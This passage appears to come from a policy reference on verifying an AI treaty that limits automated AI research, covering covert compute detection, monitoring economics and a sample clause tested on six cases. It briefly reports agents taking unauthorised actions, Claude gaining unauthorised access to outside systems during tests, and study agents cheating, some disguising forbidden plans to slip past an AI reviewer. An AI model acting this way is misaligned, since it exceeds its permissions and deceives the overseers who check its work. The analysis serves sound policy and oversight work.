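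Most of the remaining gains seem to appear only at large scale. Two changes made up 88% of the gains that could be reconstructed, measured logarithmically: the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, and a better rule for dividing computing between a model's size and its training data. The Transformer's advantage grew with the accuracy required, from about eight times the LSTM's efficiency at a modest level to 29 times at a stricter one. The models in these tests had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

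This is good evidence that a small laboratory would struggle to tell which of its ideas matter, but weaker evidence that it would find nothing important, because the experiments that produced the Transformer used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, by Barnett's estimate. A state could test hundreds of ideas in secret and check later whether they work at scale.

A state doing undeclared research would eventually need a large cluster, and inspectors are most likely to know about the large ones. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the training code at monitored sites for methods that nobody has published or declared. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had developed it elsewhere. The review cannot help if the state also has a large cluster that inspectors do not know about.

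### When a project needs chips but few experts

Secret weapons programmes have often been discovered through the people working on them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Frontier AI research also depends on a fairly small group, perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide by Scher's estimate. An intelligence agency could watch for members of this group who change jobs, stop publishing or move to the same remote town.

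Agents weaken this method. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left one agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents found seven improvements in 93 five-minute training runs, which took less than eight hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. *RSI-Master* (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve small open models, using either one H100 or eight Nvidia H20s.

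None of this is frontier research. Karpathy's agent worked on 630 lines of code, and a leading laboratory's training code is vastly longer. But Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. Until then a secret project needs both experts and chips, but afterwards "only compute is needed". The project would still need a capable model. Renting one from a company would leave the company with records, so the project would more likely use a model with public weights or steal one. Scher doubts that companies' security could keep out a well-resourced state.

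A smaller staff also means fewer people who might talk. Suppose each person in a secret programme has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. With 500 people, at least one will almost certainly reveal it within a year. With 20 people the chance is 33%, and with five it is 10%. People would still leave some traces, since someone has to buy the chips, install the cooling and sign the order, but most of these people need not know what the building is for.

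### Finding a hidden site

A large enough group of chips can be detected by its power use and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signs become less noticeable as a data centre gets smaller. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and eight use about as much power as an electric shower.

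Satellites can find most undisguised sites with 10,000 or more H100s. This threshold rests on one open-source study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a state could perhaps hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and Baker and colleagues think an underwater site would be hard to detect with the usual methods.

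A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could break the main rule in MIRI's draft. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training altogether. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper end of Barnett's range for the largest models of 2025, would take eight years, which is too long to be a useful way to train a frontier model.

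Investigators can also use chip sales records to look for undeclared research. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because several small sites can train one model together. Tracking works much better for new chips than for those sold before the treaty.

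### Whistleblowers, intelligence and challenge inspections

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The suggested model for whistleblowing is a domestic program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body that exposed a government ministry would have no fine to share, so it would need a fund for fixed rewards. It would also need countries willing to give asylum to informants and their families.

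The closest arms-control precedent suggests that informants can expose undeclared research, but may take years to do so. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme's size. It employed thousands of people, and the Biological Weapons Convention had already been in force for 14 years. A project with 20 staff could stay hidden longer, and AI could change a great deal in much less than 14 years.

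Treaties already protect some intelligence gathering. From SALT I in 1972 to New START, arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow have allowed each side to monitor the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and forbidden interference with them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than 50 years, so negotiators have existing language to copy. An AI treaty could forbid states to disguise a data centre's cooling or falsify its electricity records. But no government would promise not to interfere with foreign hackers and spies, who are the most likely to find a small site.

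Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain went to war partly over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Even when an agency is right, it may be unable to prove it without exposing its source. The treaty therefore needs a way to check suspicions using evidence that both sides can see.

Challenge inspections can help detect undeclared research. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever demanded one. A government that did so would be publicly accusing another, and would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing and a retaliatory demand whatever they found. An AI treaty could reduce these risks by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that it may use without stating a suspicion. New START allowed each side 18 a year,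 but only at declared bases.

Advance notice is also a problem, because the chemical convention gives the host at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country. Nobody can move a 10-megawatt data centre in that time, but two people with a van can move eight chips, and chips leave no chemical residue. Challenge inspections therefore work well against large hidden sites but poorly against small laboratories. Scher also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Searching files and computers under such a warrant might uncover notes of experiments even after the chips had gone.

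### How long the other side has to respond

Finding a secret programme after 14 years is too late if the programme needs only one year to succeed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan models how much time there would be to find one. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research. Both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to catch up with the halted leader if the follower secretly resumed work on capabilities.

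If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from absorbing what the leader already knows, so it slows down as less remains to copy. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because the gap between the two countries' models is the same but the follower has more chips. The leader may therefore be reassured by its visible lead even though it has less time to respond.

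Gan next asks when both countries would find enough monitoring worth its price. In the example, a country scores 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring exposes a cheat at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so the chance of exposing one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then resumes its own research and both score 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

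*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

Each country loses 27 × *m* points to this monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The rate *m* therefore cannot exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after month 18.9, and from then on each country would lose more to monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

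| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |

Each row changes one thing. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, which is as long as the example can test it. A party that started cheating later could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

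Even successful deterrence leaves a large risk in this model. At the start, a 32% chance of exposure within the year is enough to make cheating unattractive, so a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

The dates themselves deserve little weight, because Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration and assumes that every finding is true and public. The cost of monitoring leaves out secrets that might leak through inspections. The model treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the simulation's own, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart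 such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible.

The reason given for the shrinking window is more convincing, since it depends only on chips accumulating while the leading models stop improving. It applies most directly to a full pause. If a treaty lets authorised research continue, a secret programme has to overtake models that are still improving, which takes longer.

Automation could raise the cost of monitoring, because a project with few staff has few potential informants. In Gan's example, doubling that cost is enough to prevent an agreement from the start. To counter this, a treaty could slow the growth in computing. Scher and colleagues would let their agreement's executive council cap yearly AI chip production, so that no country could build up the capacity for a quick breakout. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing stopped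 growing. Inspectors could also check a production cap far more easily than find a small laboratory, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

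## A sample clause tested on six disputed cases

The draft article below is this reference's own illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are placeholders.

> **Automated AI research**
>
> 1. "Automated AI research" means work in which an AI system proposes, runs or judges changes to how developers train AI models, or itself trains or modifies a model.
> 2. Each Party shall prevent AI systems in its jurisdiction from training or modifying any model unless a named person has specifically authorised the work in advance. The authorisation shall state the purpose, the models that will do the work, the models they may change, the most computing they may use, and an end date.
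> 3. No authorisation may allow a developer to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP a month for training in automated AI research, or allow a model to do AI research within 90 days of the end of its training.
> 4. A Party that discovers a breach of paragraph 2 by an AI system in its jurisdiction shall stop the work and notify the other Parties within 72 hours.
> 5. Paragraph 3 does not apply to research intended to make AI systems safer.

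The definition names an activity, so states need not agree on what "itself" means in "improving itself". Paragraph 2 makes legality depend on a prior record because inspectors can look for a record. The limits in paragraph 3 also bind whoever signs the authorisation. About 10,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a month at 40% of their rated speed. Paragraph 4 lets a government disclose an accident before a rival discovers it and suspects a secret programme. Paragraph 5 exists because delay reduces the danger only if safety research advances in the meantime.

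The words "or modifying" close a gap in MIRI's treaty text. *Article II* defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by search or learning. An agent could change parameters without any obvious training by averaging those of two existing models.

Earlier drafts also include reporting duties. Under *Article IV*, a state that discovers a training run above the treaty's thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the international agency approves. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require states to report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council and would set up a hotline between leaders. Neither draft clearly covers a small run that an agent starts without being asked. The sample clause covers runs of every size, which causes problems in two of the cases.

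The table compares it with an approval-only clause: "No AI system shall train or modify an AI model without human approval."

| Case | Approval-only clause | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher approves a batch of recipe changes overnight | Legal | Legal, if the record is complete and the agents' model is old enough |
| An agent starts an extra fine-tuning run to finish its task | Unclear | Illegal, and the state must report it |
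| A government decrees a closed loop | Legal | Illegal if open-ended, otherwise legal within the limits |
| Safety research also raises capability | Legal | Legal, even beyond the limits |
| A private user's agent fine-tunes an open-weight model | Unclear | Illegal, unless the user wrote an authorisation |
| A deployed model keeps learning from use | Legal after one approval | Depends on when its training "ended" |

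### A batch of recipe changes

Agents propose 300 changes to a training recipe. A researcher reads a summary, approves the batch with one click and goes home, and the agents train 300 small models overnight. If each model takes 10²⁰ FLOP, the batch uses 0.3% of the developer's monthly allowance. Both clauses permit this, and they should, because governments want to keep this kind of research.

The inspector would have good evidence. The authorisation is signed, the log's fingerprint shows that the log existed that evening, and the cluster's scheduler lists 300 runs. Chip measurements can confirm that the cluster did roughly that much training. The inspector can check all of this without reading the recipe.

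Overnight, however, an agent combines two of the changes and trains a 301st model. The laboratory would say that the researcher had authorised a search for a better recipe. A rival government could reply that the researcher had authorised only 300 changes, because the word "specifically" limits the authorisation to those. Scher and colleagues face a similar problem with large runs. In their draft, the international body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the state reports each one when the developer makes it. A researcher could likewise authorise a range of changes rather than a list.

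Their draft is stricter about using the results. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a laboratory could discover a new technique overnight but could not try it on a larger model until the international body had added it to the list. The sample clause has no such check.

### An extra fine-tuning run

A researcher asks an agent to find out why a model misreads handwritten invoices. The agent decides that it needs 50,000 labelled examples, fine-tunes a small model to label them, and reports its findings. The fine-tuning run takes 40 minutes on one H100, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nobody told the agent whether it could train a model.

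Under the approval-only clause, a lawyer could argue that approving the task also approved the means. The sample clause rules out this argument because no authorisation named a model that the agent could change. The state must then notify its rivals of the agent's action, even though many engineers would consider it good initiative.

Agents do add steps that nobody asked for. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

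A scheduler that checks permissions would block the run. Without that check, the scheduler would still list the run, and the listing would prove the breach. The evidence would be weaker if the agent rented a chip from another company, because the laboratory's own records might show only a small payment.

The two states would probably argue about when the 72 hours began. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how late a discovery can be. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and found three. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. If the 72 hours began at discovery,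 a government could report such an incident on time seven months after it happened, and a government that never searched would never have anything to report.

Too many reports would also be a problem. A laboratory whose agents started 100 such runs a day would generate more than 36,000 notices a year, and the few that mattered would be easy to miss. Condon reports that Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with China, but thousands of notices about invoices would not be useful for that.

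### A closed loop by decree

The approval-only clause permits the earlier decree, which let a national laboratory's agents develop successor models "until further notice". The sample clause does not, because the decree has no end date and does not specify the models or a computing budget. The ministry could easily make the decree comply by listing the models in an annex, stating a computing budget and setting an end date of 31 December 2099.

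The limits in paragraph 3 are harder to get around. With a 90-day wait before each successor may do research, the loop can complete at most about four generations a year, even if training takes no time. If training takes a month, the maximum is three. Without the wait, a laboratory that needed two weeks to train each new version could complete 26.

The decree could be secret, so inspectors might never see it. At a declared site they could still compare the amount of training with the monthly limit, and use fingerprints of the models' parameters to identify which version was doing the research. Logs with no human decisions would suggest a closed loop, but the sample clause does not prohibit closed loops. It also does not limit how many agents search for ideas, because running a finished model is not training.

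Rivals could also dispute what counts as one developer. A government with five national laboratories could claim five monthly allowances, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and have the laboratories share their results.

Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so no government could evade the rule by decree. This is much stricter than *Article IV*, under which the agency's silence counts as consent. The United States could stop the Chinese decree, but China could also stop a medium-sized American run for any reason. Neither government is likely to accept that in a treaty meant to leave authorised research alone.

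### Safety research that also raises capability

Agents can already do some safety research well. The best evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. In the study, agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
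|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Making knowingly false statements under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source does not support |
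| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group influence the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information |
| Reward hacking | Satisfying a measure of the goal instead of the user's actual wishes |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. An AI monitor read the code beforehand and rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used the test questions. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents could see one another's results.

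On each benchmark, a method was scored by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. If a model scored 60% before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that did very well on two but brought no improvement on a third scored zero overall.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

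Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

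In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is useful safety research, but it also involves one AI model modifying a stronger one, which is what a ban on self-improvement is meant to control.

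### Keeping the exemption from swallowing the rule

Suppose a laboratory's agents, while trying to reduce hallucination, find a training method that also raises the model's score on a set of research tasks from 40% to 48%. The approval-only clause permits the work because somebody approved it. The sample clause also permits it, and paragraph 5 lifts the compute limit and the waiting period because the project's purpose was safety. The laboratory could then use the method in its next large model. As with any purpose test, it could also justify most of its other work by citing a safety purpose.

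The August study would not have screened out such a method, because its capability check rejected methods only if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This was sensible for the study, since making a model useless is an easy way to make it safer, but a treaty also has to check for gains. Some safety improvements probably make a model a better researcher, too. An agent that stops gaming its tests or hiding its uncertainty will produce more reliable experiments.

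The connection was even closer in Anthropic's earlier experiment on weak supervision, where succeeding at a safety problem meant getting more capability out of the strong model.

An inspector could read the registered plan and the code, and test the model before and after the work, but none of this would show whether the laboratory had wanted safety or capability. Statements of purpose written by agents would be especially poor evidence. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. Most of these were attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same model, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer.

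States could also disagree about what safety means. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment research is supplying tools for censorship and calls deliberate misuse of alignment methods a real risk. If a Chinese project trained a model to avoid political topics, China could register the project as safety research while the United States called it censorship.

The exemption should therefore depend on things that inspectors can measure. It need not lift the compute limit for work like the August study. If all 1,601 methods ran for their full half hour at 40% of the chip's rated speed, they used about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of the sample clause's monthly allowance. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so testing a single remedy could require many long runs. If the exemption is small, projects that need such runs would have to compete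 with capability research for the ordinary allowance.

The case for lifting the waiting period is better, because a new model may find flaws that older ones miss. Sonnet 5, a weaker model, did most of the job, which is some evidence that laboratories could manage with the waiting period in place. However, it scored only two points below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 against 158), so its result is weak evidence about models much further behind.

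The exemption should also end when a method turns out to raise capability. Miotti's draft defines an "algorithmic improvement" as anything that improves AI capabilities or reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI. This definition usefully ignores purpose, but it is too broad to decide when the exemption ends, because safety training that needs less data would itself count as an algorithmic improvement. Sonnet 5's winning method, for example, used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than some published safety-training methods. A rise in the score on agreed research tasks would be a better trigger.

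A treaty cannot make a laboratory's staff forget a method they have discovered. Scher and colleagues propose that each state set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. The AI Futures Project's rule for safety research would instead require publication. Containment suits a treaty that halts progress, because publication would spread the method to everyone. Publication makes more sense if the treaty lets authorised research continue, since containing a discovery would give one laboratory an advantage.

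Scher and colleagues allow only individual exemptions, not a general one for safety research. They doubt that automated safety research will solve the hardest problems in time, because early systems may be too weak and more capable ones may be unsafe to use. The August study does not refute this, since it covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Drafters can probably keep a small exemption from undermining the rule, but it would mainly help research on failures like these, which are easier to study.

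### A private user's agent

A shop owner asks an agent to write better replies to customers. The agent downloads a published open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old emails using the owner's gaming computer. Under the approval-only clause, the fine-tuning run is legal only if asking for better replies counts as approving it. Under the sample clause, it is illegal because the owner did not write an authorisation listing models and computing limits. If the government found out, it would have to report the shop to rival governments.

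It almost certainly would not. Inspectors have no access to home computers, and a treaty that gave them access would be intolerable. The only evidence might be a modified model that the owner chose to publish.

A minimum size would exclude these cases. Scher and colleagues chose their 10²² FLOP reporting threshold partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware. A home computer running at 40% of its rated speed would therefore need roughly two to eight years to reach the threshold.

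Small runs can still be harmful, though. If half an hour of training on one chip can make a small model much safer, a similar run could presumably remove its safeguards. That danger comes more from people misusing models than from AI systems improving themselves, and ordinary criminal law is a better way to deal with it.

The harder dispute is over who counts as a private user. A laboratory could ask its employees to run experiments at home, or a government could coordinate 10,000 home computers, which together might match 2,000 H100s. *Article II* addresses the second workaround by counting chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, even if they are in different places.

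### A model that keeps learning

A company's customer-service model updates its parameters every night using that day's conversations. Under the approval-only clause, somebody approves the service at launch and never has to review it again, even if the model is very different a year later.

The sample clause requires an authorisation with an end date, which is an improvement, but its waiting period starts at "the end of its training". The company would say training ended at launch and later updates are maintenance, while a rival could say training never ends, so the model is never allowed to do AI research. This disagreement would matter as soon as a customer asked the model to debug training code.

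The states could also disagree about how to count the updates. *Article II* treats them as training but does not specify whether a year's updates are one run or 365. If each update uses 10²⁰ FLOP, it is far below MIRI's reporting threshold on its own, but the combined total reaches the threshold after 100 nights.

An inspector could use parameter fingerprints and chip measurements to confirm that the nightly training took place, but not to determine what the model had learned. The conversations that could show this are private.

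Models can also learn without changing their parameters. In the August study, the agents began each round with no memory of earlier ones except a file recording what they had tried and how it had scored. Their results kept improving even though their parameters stayed the same. The sample clause does not cover this kind of learning. Covering it would make every saved note a potential breach, so the omission is probably worth accepting.

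### The revised article

To handle the overnight batch, the clause must allow authorisation for a range of changes. For the decree, it needs a maximum term and a decision on each successor that no authority can waive. For the extra fine-tuning run, it needs a duty to search for breaches and a way to separate serious breaches from trivial ones. The safety exemption must also be narrower, and private users need a separate exemption.

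The continually learning model needs a rule for restarting its waiting period, and the compute threshold matters a great deal. If the wait restarted after every 10²² FLOP of updates, the model in the example would spend 90 of every 100 days waiting, compared with 90 of every 1,000 days at 10²³ FLOP.

> 1. "Automated AI research" means work in which an AI system proposes, runs or judges changes to how developers train AI models, or itself trains or modifies a model. Successive updates to one model count as one training run.
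> 2. Each Party shall prevent AI systems in its jurisdiction from training or modifying any model unless a named person has authorised the work in advance. The authorisation shall state the purpose, the permitted changes, the models that will do the work, the models they may change, a computing limit, and an end date no more than six months away. A named person shall separately decide whether each new model may do AI research, and no authority may waive this requirement.
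> 3. No authorisation may allow a developer to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP a month for training in automated AI research, or allow a model to do AI research within 90 days of the end of its initial development. The 90 days start again whenever later updates add another 10²³ FLOP. Laboratories under one government's direction count as one developer.
> 4. Each Party shall make developers compare their training runs with their authorisations every month, and shall stop any unauthorised run it discovers. It shall notify the other Parties within 72 hours if the run used more than 10²⁰ FLOP, or if the resulting model left the laboratory or trained another model. It shall report other unauthorised runs in a quarterly summary.
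> 5. A safety project may use a model during the model's 90-day wait if the Party registers the project and its tests in advance and the project uses no more than 10²² FLOP for training. If a method raises a model's score on the agreed research tasks by more than the agreed margin, the developer shall publish the method, and the exemption shall no longer cover work on it.
> 6. Paragraphs 2 to 4 do not apply to training below 10²² FLOP on no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, unless a frontier model developer, or someone working for one, carries it out. Chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are.
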